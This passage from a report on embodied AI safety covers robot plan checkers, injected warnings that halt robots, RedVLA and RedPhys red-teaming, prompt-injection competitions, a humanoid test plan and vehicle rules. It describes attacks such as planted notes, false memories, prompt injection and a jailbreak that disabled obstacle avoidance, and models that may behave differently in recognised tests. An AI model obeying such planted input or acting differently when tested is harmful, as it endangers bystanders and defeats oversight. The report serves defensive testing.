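| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

RoboGuard didn't intervene at all in 82% of the attacks. One reason may be that its original tests mostly concerned where a robot should go, whereas many household dangers come from combining objects, such as a candle and a curtain. Another may be that RoboGuard loses information when it turns an instruction into a plan. *RoboJailBench* (2026) found that words such as "boiling" can disappear at this step.

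The 23.9% figure is hard to explain, because even if every attack RoboGuard caught would otherwise have caused harm, the rate should have fallen only to about 30%. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again, but it couldn't have done that in trials where it never intervened. Some of the improvement may have another cause.

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked 91% of safe requests. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a checker. *RoboSafe* (2025), the paper that introduced the checker, had reported a negligible delay. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules and no AI, took no measurable time and blocked 3% of safe requests, but it prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

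A checker that needs several seconds can review a plan before the robot sets off, but it would react too slowly to a child running into the room, so it can't replace a distance limit.

### The same movement over a cup and over a hand

Limits on a robot's movement aren't enough to prevent harm. In Barez's example, a robot arm pours from a kettle with the same motion over a cup and over a child's hand. The arm can stay outside every forbidden zone and still scald someone, because the water travels beyond the arm.

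A designer could forbid the robot to tilt a hot kettle when a hand is within 20 centimetres of where the water will land. To apply this rule, the safety layer has to recognise the kettle, detect whether the water is hot and find the hand. A sensor can measure the temperature, but recognising the kettle and finding the hand usually require an AI model that interprets camera images, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. The rule would also stop the robot from filling a cup that someone is holding.

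Even 20 centimetres may be too little, because an emergency stop can't stop water that has already left the spout. The water takes about 0.2 seconds to fall that far, and a hand moving at one metre per second covers the same distance in that time.

Giving the checker a picture of the scene doesn't solve this yet. When Wang and colleagues added the robot's camera image to the text that Llama Guard used to check plans, the share of attacks it missed rose from 44% to 66%. They suspect that the image, which mostly shows harmless household objects, diluted the signs of an attack.

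The most reliable protection may be to restrict what the robot can handle. In a home with small children, the safety layer could stop the robot from picking up kettles or knives. The robot would be less useful, but the layer would only have to recognise the object, not judge every possible use of it.

### When stopping causes harm

An industrial arm on a fixed base can usually stop safely by cutting its power and locking its brakes, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright. The draft ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* notes that such machines "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a rigid rod 1.3 metres tall tips over, its top hits the floor at about 6 metres per second, four times the walking speed in the earlier example. A humanoid's joints would bend as it fell, so this is only a rough guide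 to how hard one might hit a person.

Agility Robotics encountered this problem with its warehouse humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Agility added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even with these changes, the company kept the robots behind barriers when their movements posed a risk to people.

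Its newest model, Digit 5, appeared in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot watches for people and then moves away, stops or sits down. Sitting should be a better safe state than standing still, because a seated robot has less far to fall.

A safe stop also has to account for the robot's load. IBF Solutions reports that the revised standard for industrial robots requires a "normal stop" that doesn't unintentionally release what the robot is holding, for use at the end of a shift, for example. This is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop routinely.

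A robotaxi won't fall over when it stops, but on a one-lane street it may block an ambulance. The safe response may be to keep driving until it can pull over, but a backup controller needs working sensors and some ability to drive to do this. These added functions make the controller harder to verify.

### Stops that an attacker can trigger

If anyone can stop a robot, an attacker can too. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a home robot whose model received pictures, tasks and transcripts of nearby speech. When they added short, ordinary safety warnings to the transcripts, the robot stopped in up to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model and the warnings. Several different warnings generally worked better than one repeated warning. The models seemed to treat each new warning as independent confirmation, although all came from the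 same attacker.

The researchers then tried seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. Telling the models to distrust audio greatly reduced the number of stops, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, stopped in only 10% of attack trials, but in another 88% it used its turn to acknowledge the warning instead of working. It often did this without an attack too. Steinberg and Gal recommend protections outside the model, such as hardware interlocks and software that verifies a speaker's voice before the model receives the words.

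An emergency stop can't require a password, because it has to work for a stranger trapped under the robot's arm. Designers can restrict access by physical reach instead. Anyone next to the robot should be able to press a stop button on its body, but a stop sent over a network should require proof of identity, which the Vision 60's app didn't. Restarting the robot should also require authorization, or an attacker could cancel a genuine stop.

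A prankster can still press the button. If the stop itself is safe, the main cost is lost time.

### What independence requires

An attacker with root access can disable any limit that runs on the robot's main computer. On some robots, even the language model can do this. In the RoboPAIR attack, for example, a Go2 was made to switch off its obstacle avoidance. The safety layer therefore needs its own processor, every motor command must pass through that processor, and the main computer must not be able to loosen the layer's limits.

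NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer module has a safety processor that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clock and connections. Agility uses the module in Digit 5 to detect people. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, an earlier Digit had a safety computer that met performance level d, an industrial rating that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The rating covers equipment faults, so it is little evidence of how well the computer would withstand an attacker who sends it forged commands or updates.

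Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with capable hands might physically remove its own safeguards, which makes them harder to secure than the guard on a fixed machine.

**Sensing.** Two computers aren't independent if the same false picture misleads both. The chance that an attack gets past both the planner and the layer is

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(layer fails | planner fails)

A safety layer offers less protection if the attacks that fool the planner also tend to fool the layer. Suppose a forged label fools the planner in 10% of attacks and the safety layer in 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.5% of attacks, but if the layer fails in half of the attacks that fool the planner, both fail in 5%. RoboGuard is vulnerable to such shared failures because it ran on GPT-4o, like the planner it checked, and relied on the same map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge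 that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail.

A laser scanner that measures distance is more independent, because words can't mislead it. An attacker would have to fool it another way, such as with the laser pulses used against car sensors. But the scanner also can't read the word "bleach" on a bottle. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) similarly says that safety filters don't determine whether the robot's estimate of its situation is valid or whether the proposed action makes sense.

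**Authority to command.** A robot can obey every safety limit while following instructions from someone with no authority to give them. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when it sees a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a collision monitor would allow it.

The AuthGuard-R system requires an authorised operator to approve a mission with a digital signature, a code that others can't forge without the operator's secret key. The mission lists the robot, the objects, the permitted areas and the time allowed. A program outside the model compares each action with the mission, and a separate check looks for physical danger. The robot acts only if both approve. The program also records where each piece of information came from. Text read by the camera can report that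 a station is closed, but it can't change the destination.

In a preliminary test with two models, the planners followed an attacker's change to the mission in 109 of 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions without having to recognise an attack. But if a notice changing the mission is genuine, the robot has to ask the operator for a new mission. The method also suits deliveries better than a request to tidy the kitchen, where nobody can list every object in advance. A signed order can still be a mistake. For example, the remote worker who wrongly answered a Waymo's question about a school bus was authorised to answer it.

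Designers also have to decide who may relax a safety limit. NVIDIA describes an automated forklift whose sensors mistake the walls of a trailer for obstacles. Cameras in the building can temporarily mute the forklift's onboard protection when nobody is in the loading area. If a camera's view deteriorates, the protection comes back on. This is sensible for handling faults, but an attacker who could forge the cameras' signal could switch off the protection with people nearby. A signal that loosens a limit therefore needs stronger authentication than one that tightens it.

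### Which harms the layers can bound

| Harm | Protection outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person | Speed and distance limits, takeover controller | Sensors miss the person, or the brakes are weaker than assumed |
| Crushing or cutting | Force limits | The robot holds something sharp |
| Burns, poisoning or fire | Limits on what the robot may handle, plan checks | The layer misidentifies an object or has no rule for it |
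| Wrong delivery or secret filming | Signed missions | The mission is too broad, or the operator is malicious |
| Loss of service | Authenticated remote stops, controlled restarts | Someone presses the button or stands in the way |

The case for a safety layer is strongest for collisions, because engineers can calculate a safe distance and measure whether the robot keeps to it. There is no comparable formula for burns or poisoning, so a manufacturer that wants to claim protection against them has to test whether the layer recognises dangerous objects and situations, including ones an attacker has disguised.

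## What would adversarial testing before deployment need to cover?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. For a robot, it would have to cover every channel an attacker can reach, include attackers who learn from failed attempts, and check what the machine physically does as a result. Two methods from 2026 each cover part of this. RedVLA tests for physical harm without changing the robot's instructions. RedPhys tests many kinds of attack, but none of its tests involve moving a robot.

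### Moving one object until the robot does harm

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one hazardous object to each scene in ordinary simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one scene, the robot had to put a bowl on the stove, and a knife lay along the bowl's rim. The robot picked up the knife instead and carried it through the rest of the task.

With the order fixed, the method looks for a starting scene s that solves

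maximise over s: E[harm(τ)], subject to reward(τ) ≥ δ

Here τ is everything the robot does from that starting point, E is the average over repeated runs, and δ is the reward that counts as completing the task. The condition keeps the test fair, because anyone can make a robot hit something by boxing it in. In practice, the search moves only the added object, and people check that the robot could still do the task safely. It works like this:

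1. Testers run the task without the hazard and record where the robot's hand travels, where the gripper closes and where the arm shakes.
2. A person puts the object in one of those places and checks on one model that it can lead to the intended harm.
3. Software runs the model under test. If nothing harmful happens, it moves the object about a centimetre towards the point where the hand passed closest or the gripper closed.
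4. The software repeats the third step up to ten times.

The search doesn't need the model's weights. The simulator checks for three types of violation:

- *State-level* violations happen in a single moment, such as gripping a knife or knocking over a wine bottle.
- *Cumulative* violations depend on repetition, such as knocking a bowl more than three times.
- *Conditional* violations need two events in order, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it.

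The search produced the intended harm in 64.9% of trials on OpenVLA and in 89.9% to 95.5% of trials on five other models, with the highest rate on Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Without the added object, π0.5's predecessor, π0, caused such harm in only 0.5% of runs, so the object caused nearly all of the harm.

These averages exaggerate the gap between the models because they weight ten groups of scenes equally, even though one group has 35 of the 135 scenes and several have only three. If every scene counted equally, OpenVLA would score about 87% and π0.5 about 96%.

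The rates also reflect several tries at each scene. When the researchers replayed the finished scenes once on the same model, harm occurred in 46% to 71% of trials, depending on the model. For π0.5, the rate was 59.3%, only slightly above the 57.0% for scenes in which the search hadn't yet moved the object. Much of the model's 95.5% rate under the search may therefore come from repeated tries. An attacker also gets repeated tries, so a manufacturer should report both the search rate and the single-replay rate.

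In about half of all runs, the robot both completed its task and caused the harm. A company that measured only task completion would have counted those runs as successes.

More capable models generally did more harm. OpenVLA completed the conditional violations in 23% to 28% of trials, compared with at least 70% for every other model, probably because it often failed before reaching the second step. A robot can therefore pass a safety test because it lacks the skill to carry out the harmful task, and may become dangerous after an update that makes it more capable.

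Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on real robot arms running π0 and π0.5. They put a knife on the object the robot had to pick up, or stood cups in its path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. With only ten trials per task, the true rate is uncertain, but the problem clearly occurs outside the simulator too.

They then used the recordings to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that reads π0's internal signals at every step and stops the arm if the estimated risk is too high. Half of the safe examples included a hazard that the robot had avoided, so the guard wouldn't learn to stop whenever it detected a knife. The guard cut the rate of harm from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new ones. The share of ordinary tasks the robot completed fell by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

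The guard is a useful extra barrier, but it let through nearly half of the harm on new tasks. A manufacturer should run a new search for attacks on the guarded robot, because an attacker would adapt to the guard.

RedVLA draws on a fixed library of objects and harms, so it can't reveal a danger that nobody listed. But people needed only three to five minutes to build and check each scene, or about 7 to 11 hours for all 135.

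### Why attack rates need a baseline

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 832 pictures from seven domains, including driving, grasping and household activities. Each picture came with a question about the scene, such as which way a gripper was moving. The researchers then applied 12 attack methods to the pictures or the text.

An attack counted as successful whenever the model's answer was wrong, even if the model would have been wrong without it. Average accuracy with no attack was 67.1%, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 32.9%. One method, which changes only small patches that someone could print, had a success rate of 33.0%.

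A fairer measure is the share of correct answers that the attack destroyed. If e is the error rate without an attack and A is the rate with it, that share is at least

(A − e) / (1 − e)

It could be higher, because an attack may also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

| Method | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32.9% | – |
| Printable patches | 33.0% | 0.1% |
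| Image blending | 44.8% | 17.7% |
| Strongest bounded image attack | 54.6% | 32.3% |
| Prompt injection | 64.8% | 47.5% |

Image blending, a second baseline, mixes a faint picture of the wrong answer into the original image and requires no optimisation. An elaborate method that scores 46% does little better than blending, although some methods have the harder task of keeping their changes difficult to see.

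The error rate also doesn't measure how much control the attacker has. In a smaller test on one model, prompt injection and the strongest image attack both produced about 55% wrong answers. But prompt injection raised the share of answers matching the attacker's choice by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the image attack. In a robot, the same error rate could mean an arm that makes random mistakes or one that does what the attacker wants.

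The prompt injection test assumed that the attacker could add to the model's text prompt. Someone who had compromised a robot's task queue could do this, but a passer-by with a sign couldn't, so the 64.8% result doesn't apply to attacks that use signs.

Many wrong answers would also be harmless. Reviewers judged 73.8% of the wrong answers that the attacks aimed for in driving tasks unsafe to carry out, but only 36.7% in object-handling tasks. A manufacturer can use RedPhys to find weaknesses in a planner, but must run the resulting plans on a robot or in a simulator to learn how dangerous they are.

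### What human attackers add

Both methods follow procedures that their designers fixed in advance, whereas a person can invent a new one. In *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), Andy Zou of the company Gray Swan AI argues that tests whose attacks don't adapt give a false sense of security. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents that handle email, shopping, code and other digital work. None of the agents was a robot, but the results show what happens when many people keep attacking an agent.

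*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, and every model failed in all 44 scenarios. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. This is worrying for robots because they have to read whatever is around them.

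The organisers later replayed some of the best attacks. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most models failed in nearly all of them with ten attempts. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have missed a large share of the weaknesses.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition with lower success rates, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. For some models they rose faster after several thousand attempts, perhaps because people had found a strategy they could reuse. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only minor changes.

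The 44 attacks in the replay set that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A manufacturer with a limited testing budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked against the most resistant models.

The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. In other ways it was harder, because they couldn't spread an attack over several turns and usually had to hide it from the user.

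Newer models resist these attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the researchers' own automated attacker still succeeded. It uses teams of AI agents that propose messages, receive a score for each one and share what works. It became more effective when the agents ran on more capable models, so a robot that resists attacks today may fail once attackers have better models. The researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results don't measure how well the complete product would resist attacks.

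Kurakin and colleagues also use a method that could make robot testing safer. Their attacker tries to trigger a random, usually harmless action unrelated to the user's task. On a humanoid, the goal could be to raise the left hand. If a stranger's note can make the robot do that, testers have shown, without risking an injury, that it followed someone without authority. A harmless goal doesn't test whether the robot would refuse a dangerous one, so the test team needs both.

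Testing on physical robots can't match the number of attempts in these competitions. At two minutes each, 272,000 attempts would take one robot more than a year of nonstop testing. Most of the search for attacks therefore has to run on the planner in software, and only the best attacks should be tried on the robot.

### What the tests should include

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should attack the whole product under realistic conditions, because a safe model can become dangerous when a developer connects it to other tools. For an embodied AI system, that means testing at least the following areas.

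| Area | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Input channels | Attack speech, visible text and objects, the phone app, wireless links, memory, messages from other machines and updates |
| Attacker access | Act as a stranger, a user, someone on the network, a supplier and someone with the model's weights |
| Combined attacks | Use two channels together, such as a false memory and a sign that seems to confirm it |
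| Long interactions | Plant a message, remove it and keep the robot working for hours or days |
| Physical outcome | Measure distance, force, heat and spills as well as checking the plan |
| Stopping and recovery | Stop the robot during an attack, restart it and watch what it does next |
| Fleet spread | Try each successful attack on other robots, and from one robot to another |
| Updates | Repeat old attacks and search for new ones after every change |

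*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, concludes that tests need to follow how risk passes from one type of input or output to another. Testers should therefore record how far each attack gets. For example, a spoken order might be transcribed correctly and change the plan before the safety layer blocks it. If testers record only that no harm occurred, the company won't know that the safety layer was the only barrier that worked.

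Wang, Knight and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination. Otherwise, testers may not notice that a planner and its plan checker miss the same attacks.

Speech tests need real voices in realistic settings, because synthetic speech misses much of the variation in tone and accent, and a quiet laboratory has no interruptions or background noise. Tests also need to cover whole conversations, because models trained to resist a single malicious message often remain vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

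How much access testers should assume an attacker has depends on where the model runs. A cloud provider can ban a customer who sends thousands of suspicious requests, so Wang, Knight and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker's attempts when testing cloud-hosted models. But someone who buys a robot that carries its own model can practise attacks on it at home for months without the manufacturer noticing. For that robot, the test team should have unlimited attempts and, if the weights are easy to extract, permission to retrain the model.

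To test whether an attack can spread through a fleet, testers can put a compromised robot beside several clean ones on an isolated network. They should also practise stopping the fleet. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring deployed robots may require visits to many homes, hospitals and warehouses. If an emergency update reaches 90% of 10,000 robots on the first day, 1,000 are still vulnerable, and the company needs a way to reach them.

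Even a small change in settings can justify new tests, because a developer can't predict from one model whether the change will help another. In the RedPhys study, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised one model's error rate under prompt injection from 54.6% to 66.8%. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, however, Kimi K2 was more resistant with reasoning than without it.

### Simulation, test rigs and real homes

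Simulation is best for searching for failures, because it can run thousands of dangerous scenes without hurting anyone. Its results depend on how well it reproduces friction, spills, camera blur and people. Alt and colleagues say models may also learn to recognise simulated tests and behave differently in them. They infer this from language models' ability to detect tests. They don't report it happening in a robot, but it would undermine much of the evidence if it did.

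A test rig is a real robot in a closed room with blunt knives, coloured cold water in place of boiling water, and padded dummies that measure force. It can show whether a printed note is legible in dim light and whether the robot stays upright when it stops. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer open software that automates the set-up, running and ending of such tests. They used it to evaluate six robot policies based on frontier language models. Without automation, a person has to reset the table after each attempt, which soon becomes the slowest part of the test.

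Testers can also use the rig to check how far to trust the simulator. Suppose they pick 60 scenes at random from those the robot passed in simulation and recreate them on the rig. If the robot passes all 60, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes would fail on the rig. If it fails several, they should fix the simulator before relying on its other results.

Field tests in real homes can cover conditions nobody thought to recreate, such as a dog, a mirror or a television playing in another language. Alt and colleagues note that testers can't ethically stage many dangerous situations with real people. A kitchen with a child in it is an obvious example. Field testers should therefore use attacks with harmless goals, keep a trained person within reach of the stop button and run the dangerous versions only on the rig.

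### A plan for a household humanoid

Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid robot that tidies rooms, loads the dishwasher and fetches cold drinks in homes with children. It obeys anyone in the household. A separate safety layer limits its speed and force near people and forbids it to pick up knives.

The company can't test every combination of conditions. Six input channels, five attacker goals, 20 chores, ten room layouts, four light levels, four noise levels, five positions for people and three states of memory give

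6 × 5 × 20 × 10 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,440,000 conditions

One robot would need almost 2,500 years to run 300 three-minute trials for each condition. Attacks that use two channels at once would add 3.6 million conditions, because six channels form 15 pairs.

Software engineers often deal with this by choosing tests so that every pair of values appears together at least once. With 20 chores and ten rooms to pair, that takes at least 200 tests here, and probably somewhat more. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 1,200. These tests are a good starting point, but they can miss a failure that needs four conditions at once, which an attacker may look for. After the first pass, the company should try variations of the tests that came closest to causing harm, much as RedVLA moves an object towards the robot's hand.

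It should put attacks that could seriously injure someone first, even if they seem unlikely, because an attacker can make an unlikely situation happen. Among those, it should start with attacks that a stranger can try without equipment and attacks that would work on every robot it sells. The final tests might look like this:

| Threat | What testers do | Trials | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor leaves a note | Use ten notes that try to get a knife carried to a child-sized dummy | 30 per note | Robot never lifts the knife |
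| Voice from a television | Play ten orders to open the front door over kitchen noise | 30 per order | Door stays shut |
| Child persuades the robot | Ask in ten ways for a drink from a bottle of "bleach" that holds water | 30 per request | Robot never serves it |
| False memory | Add ten entries claiming that the owner wants the stove left on, then restart the robot | 30 per entry | Stove stays off |
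| Attacker controls the planner | Send hostile movements straight to the safety layer | 3,000 | Force on the dummy stays below the limit |
| Robot needs stopping | Stop and restart it during attacks | 300 | Robot stops in time, stays upright and drops the attacker's task |
| One robot is compromised | Leave it on a network with five clean robots | Two weeks | No other robot becomes compromised |

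Testers should use the notes, orders, requests and memory entries that worked best in a software search with thousands of attempts. Each threat gets ten different attacks because repeating one note 300 times would show little about how the robot responds to other notes. Testers should also run each chore without an attack. If the robot can't load a dishwasher even then, doing no harm during an attack shouldn't count as a pass.

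At four minutes per trial, the five tests with 300 trials each need 100 hours of robot time. The safety-layer test needs another 25 hours at 30 seconds per command. Two robots could do this in about eight working days, so finding good attacks is harder than running the final trials.

If testers see no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 0.1% if they see none in 3,000. For harms that need both the planner and the safety layer to fail, the company can multiply the two rates, which gives roughly one harmful outcome in 100,000 attacks of the kinds it tested. If 100,000 households each faced one such attack a year, that would be about one harmful outcome a year. Multiplying works for collisions, because testers sent the safety layer the sort of commands that a compromised planner would send, but not for the bottle of bleach, because limits on speed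 and force wouldn't stop the robot from serving it.

If the robot lifts the knife even once, the company shouldn't sell it until engineers have found and fixed the cause, or removed the ability the attack depends on. Testers then repeat the whole plan and write new attacks against the repaired version, because a repair can create a new weakness. Rerunning the same test isn't enough, because an unsafe robot can pass by luck. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, and about an even chance of passing at least once if testers run those 300 trials 14 times.

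A zero-failure rule will also reject some fairly good robots. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The rule makes sense for tasks involving a knife, but it is too strict for a robot that occasionally takes a cup to the wrong room. For minor failures, the company can set a limit, such as three failures in 300 trials, and sell the robot with a published warning.

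The company has to write these rules before the tests begin and give someone outside the product team the power to block the sale. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that a red-team report isn't a release decision. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the company can enforce that decision.

### When the testers find nothing more

Tests that find no failures don't prove that there are none. The household plan covers 40 planted messages and requests out of a practically unlimited number, in a few rooms.

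Testers can at least estimate whether it is worth continuing. A formula that came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German ciphers in the Second World War, and that Good later applied to species, also works for types of failure:

P(next attempt reveals a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Testers can estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type of failure by dividing the number of types found exactly once by the number of attempts so far. If 10,000 attempts have revealed 12 types, five of them only once, the chance is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At that rate, another week of automated searching would probably find more types. If every type had turned up many times, the same search would be unlikely to find anything new.

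The estimate assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, so it can show that a team has run out of ideas, but not that an outsider with a different idea would fail. Companies that make digital agents address this by repeatedly inviting outsiders to attack their agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's prompt injection competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week contest now pays people to attack agents in the software that customers use. A robot maker could similarly lend robots to outside attackers before launch. It could then sell the first robots in small batches, so that a newly discovered attack would reach hundreds of homes instead of 100,000.

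## Do current rules require this testing?

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for cars and robots explicitly requires makers to test whether a planted sign or a stranger's voice can take over the machine. EU law comes closest. By August 2028, it should require some robots to resist manipulated inputs, but many humanoids may fall outside that requirement. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers how driving software responds to deliberate deception.

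In the table, "normal inputs" are cameras, microphones and other channels that work as designed during the attack.

| Rule | Machines | Status in December 2026 | Covers manipulation through normal inputs? | Outside check before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars | Binding in the EU, Japan and elsewhere | Not clearly | Yes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cars | Voluntary | Only if the maker includes it | Not required |
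| ISO 21448 | Cars | Voluntary | Accidental errors only | Not required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Self-driving cars | Due on 30 January 2027 unless enough countries object | Arguably | Yes |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Self-driving cars | Adopted, but countries must put it into national law | Arguably | Depends on the country |
| US vehicle safety standards | Cars | Binding | No | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, in general terms | For a few categories |
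| EU AI Act requirements | Robots with high-risk AI | Due by 2 August 2028 | Yes | For a few categories |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, including robots | Reporting duties apply, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Unclear | For a few categories |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Voluntary | Not specifically | Not required |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Draft | Not its main subject | Not required |

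### Why a forged sign falls between the car standards

Outside checks of car security are already routine in much of the world. UN Regulation 155 requires a car maker to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. Different national authorities can issue the two, according to proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Before a first approval, the authority must share its assessment with its counterparts in other countries, which have 14 days to comment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The authority or a testing body it appoints also tests a sample vehicle.

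The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes malicious software updates and forged satellite navigation signals. A forged navigation signal reaches the car through a normal input, as a forged road sign does, so an authority could argue that forged signs belong on the list. But the protection listed against forged messages is to verify their authenticity, which a car can't do with a road sign.

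ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should find and rank cybersecurity threats, and carmakers often use it to prepare for approval under Regulation 155. They can include planted signs in that analysis, but the standard does not address them specifically.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when low sun makes a camera system misread a sign. It also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but not cyberattacks, which are covered by other standards.

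Suppose someone puts up a board directing cars into a pedestrian street, and a self-driving car reads it correctly and obeys. The maker's security team may consider this a performance problem because nobody tampered with the software, while the safety team may consider it a security problem because someone put the board there on purpose. The company could therefore follow both standards without anyone testing such a board. The main defences against tampering don't help either. For example, a digital signature can prove that the car is running exactly the software its maker approved, but the approved software would still obey the board.

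### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of checking vehicles. They come as Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which can also fit systems such as the American one.

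Regulation 185 isn't law yet, despite the vote. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on makers. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member country should start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but a country can report that it is unable to.

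Both versions require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The maker must support this with a safety case that covers reasonably foreseeable situations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says that the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's management system and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

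An authority could use these requirements to demand tests with planted signs. Such attacks are foreseeable, since researchers stopped a Tesla in 2020 by briefly flashing a road sign. The comparison with a human is also hard to meet when an attack fools only machines, because a careful driver would ignore a meaningless printed pattern that makes a car swerve.

But the authority has to ask for such tests, and the maker may reply that the scenario is too unlikely. An official guidance document could settle this by naming planted signs and adversarial patches. The UN forum may adopt its first version in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, treats the rules as a beginning rather than final proof that the technology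 is safe.

Governments are discussing the next version of the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a European Commission proposal for an emergency recovery plan for when a whole fleet fails, which would be useful after an attack that works on every car. It also lists a Japanese paper on cars in which a single AI model turns camera input into driving commands. Japan notes that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of an accident, and wants to discuss whether these cars need their own requirements.

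The Netherlands proposes to regulate how companies manage AI, without requiring AI tests for particular products or new approvals for updated models (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would be cheaper and would adapt easily to new technology. But an auditor could rate a company's update procedure as excellent without discovering that the latest version of its model obeys forged signs.

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, so it doesn't have to wait for the UN's. It requires the maker to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk and to run a safety management system.

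### How the US system works

American car makers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, without needing government approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Acting afterwards works reasonably well when a part wears out in a few cars, but it is riskier when attackers can exploit a flaw, because the same attack may work on thousands of vehicles by the time NHTSA acts.

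Most federal standards concern the physical vehicle, such as its brakes and lights. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed how 81 of them apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. The current administration mostly wants fewer requirements. On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published 14 rules to remove obsolete text, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Removing this text doesn't make cars easier to attack, but it doesn't add the missing testing requirement either.

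NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until at least 31 July 2027. None of the 15 proposed chapter titles listed by GlobalAutoRegs mentions cybersecurity or deliberate deception. A chapter on roadworks could cover forged temporary signs, and one on testing methods could recommend red teaming, but companies would not have to follow the guidance.

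### Robots under EU law

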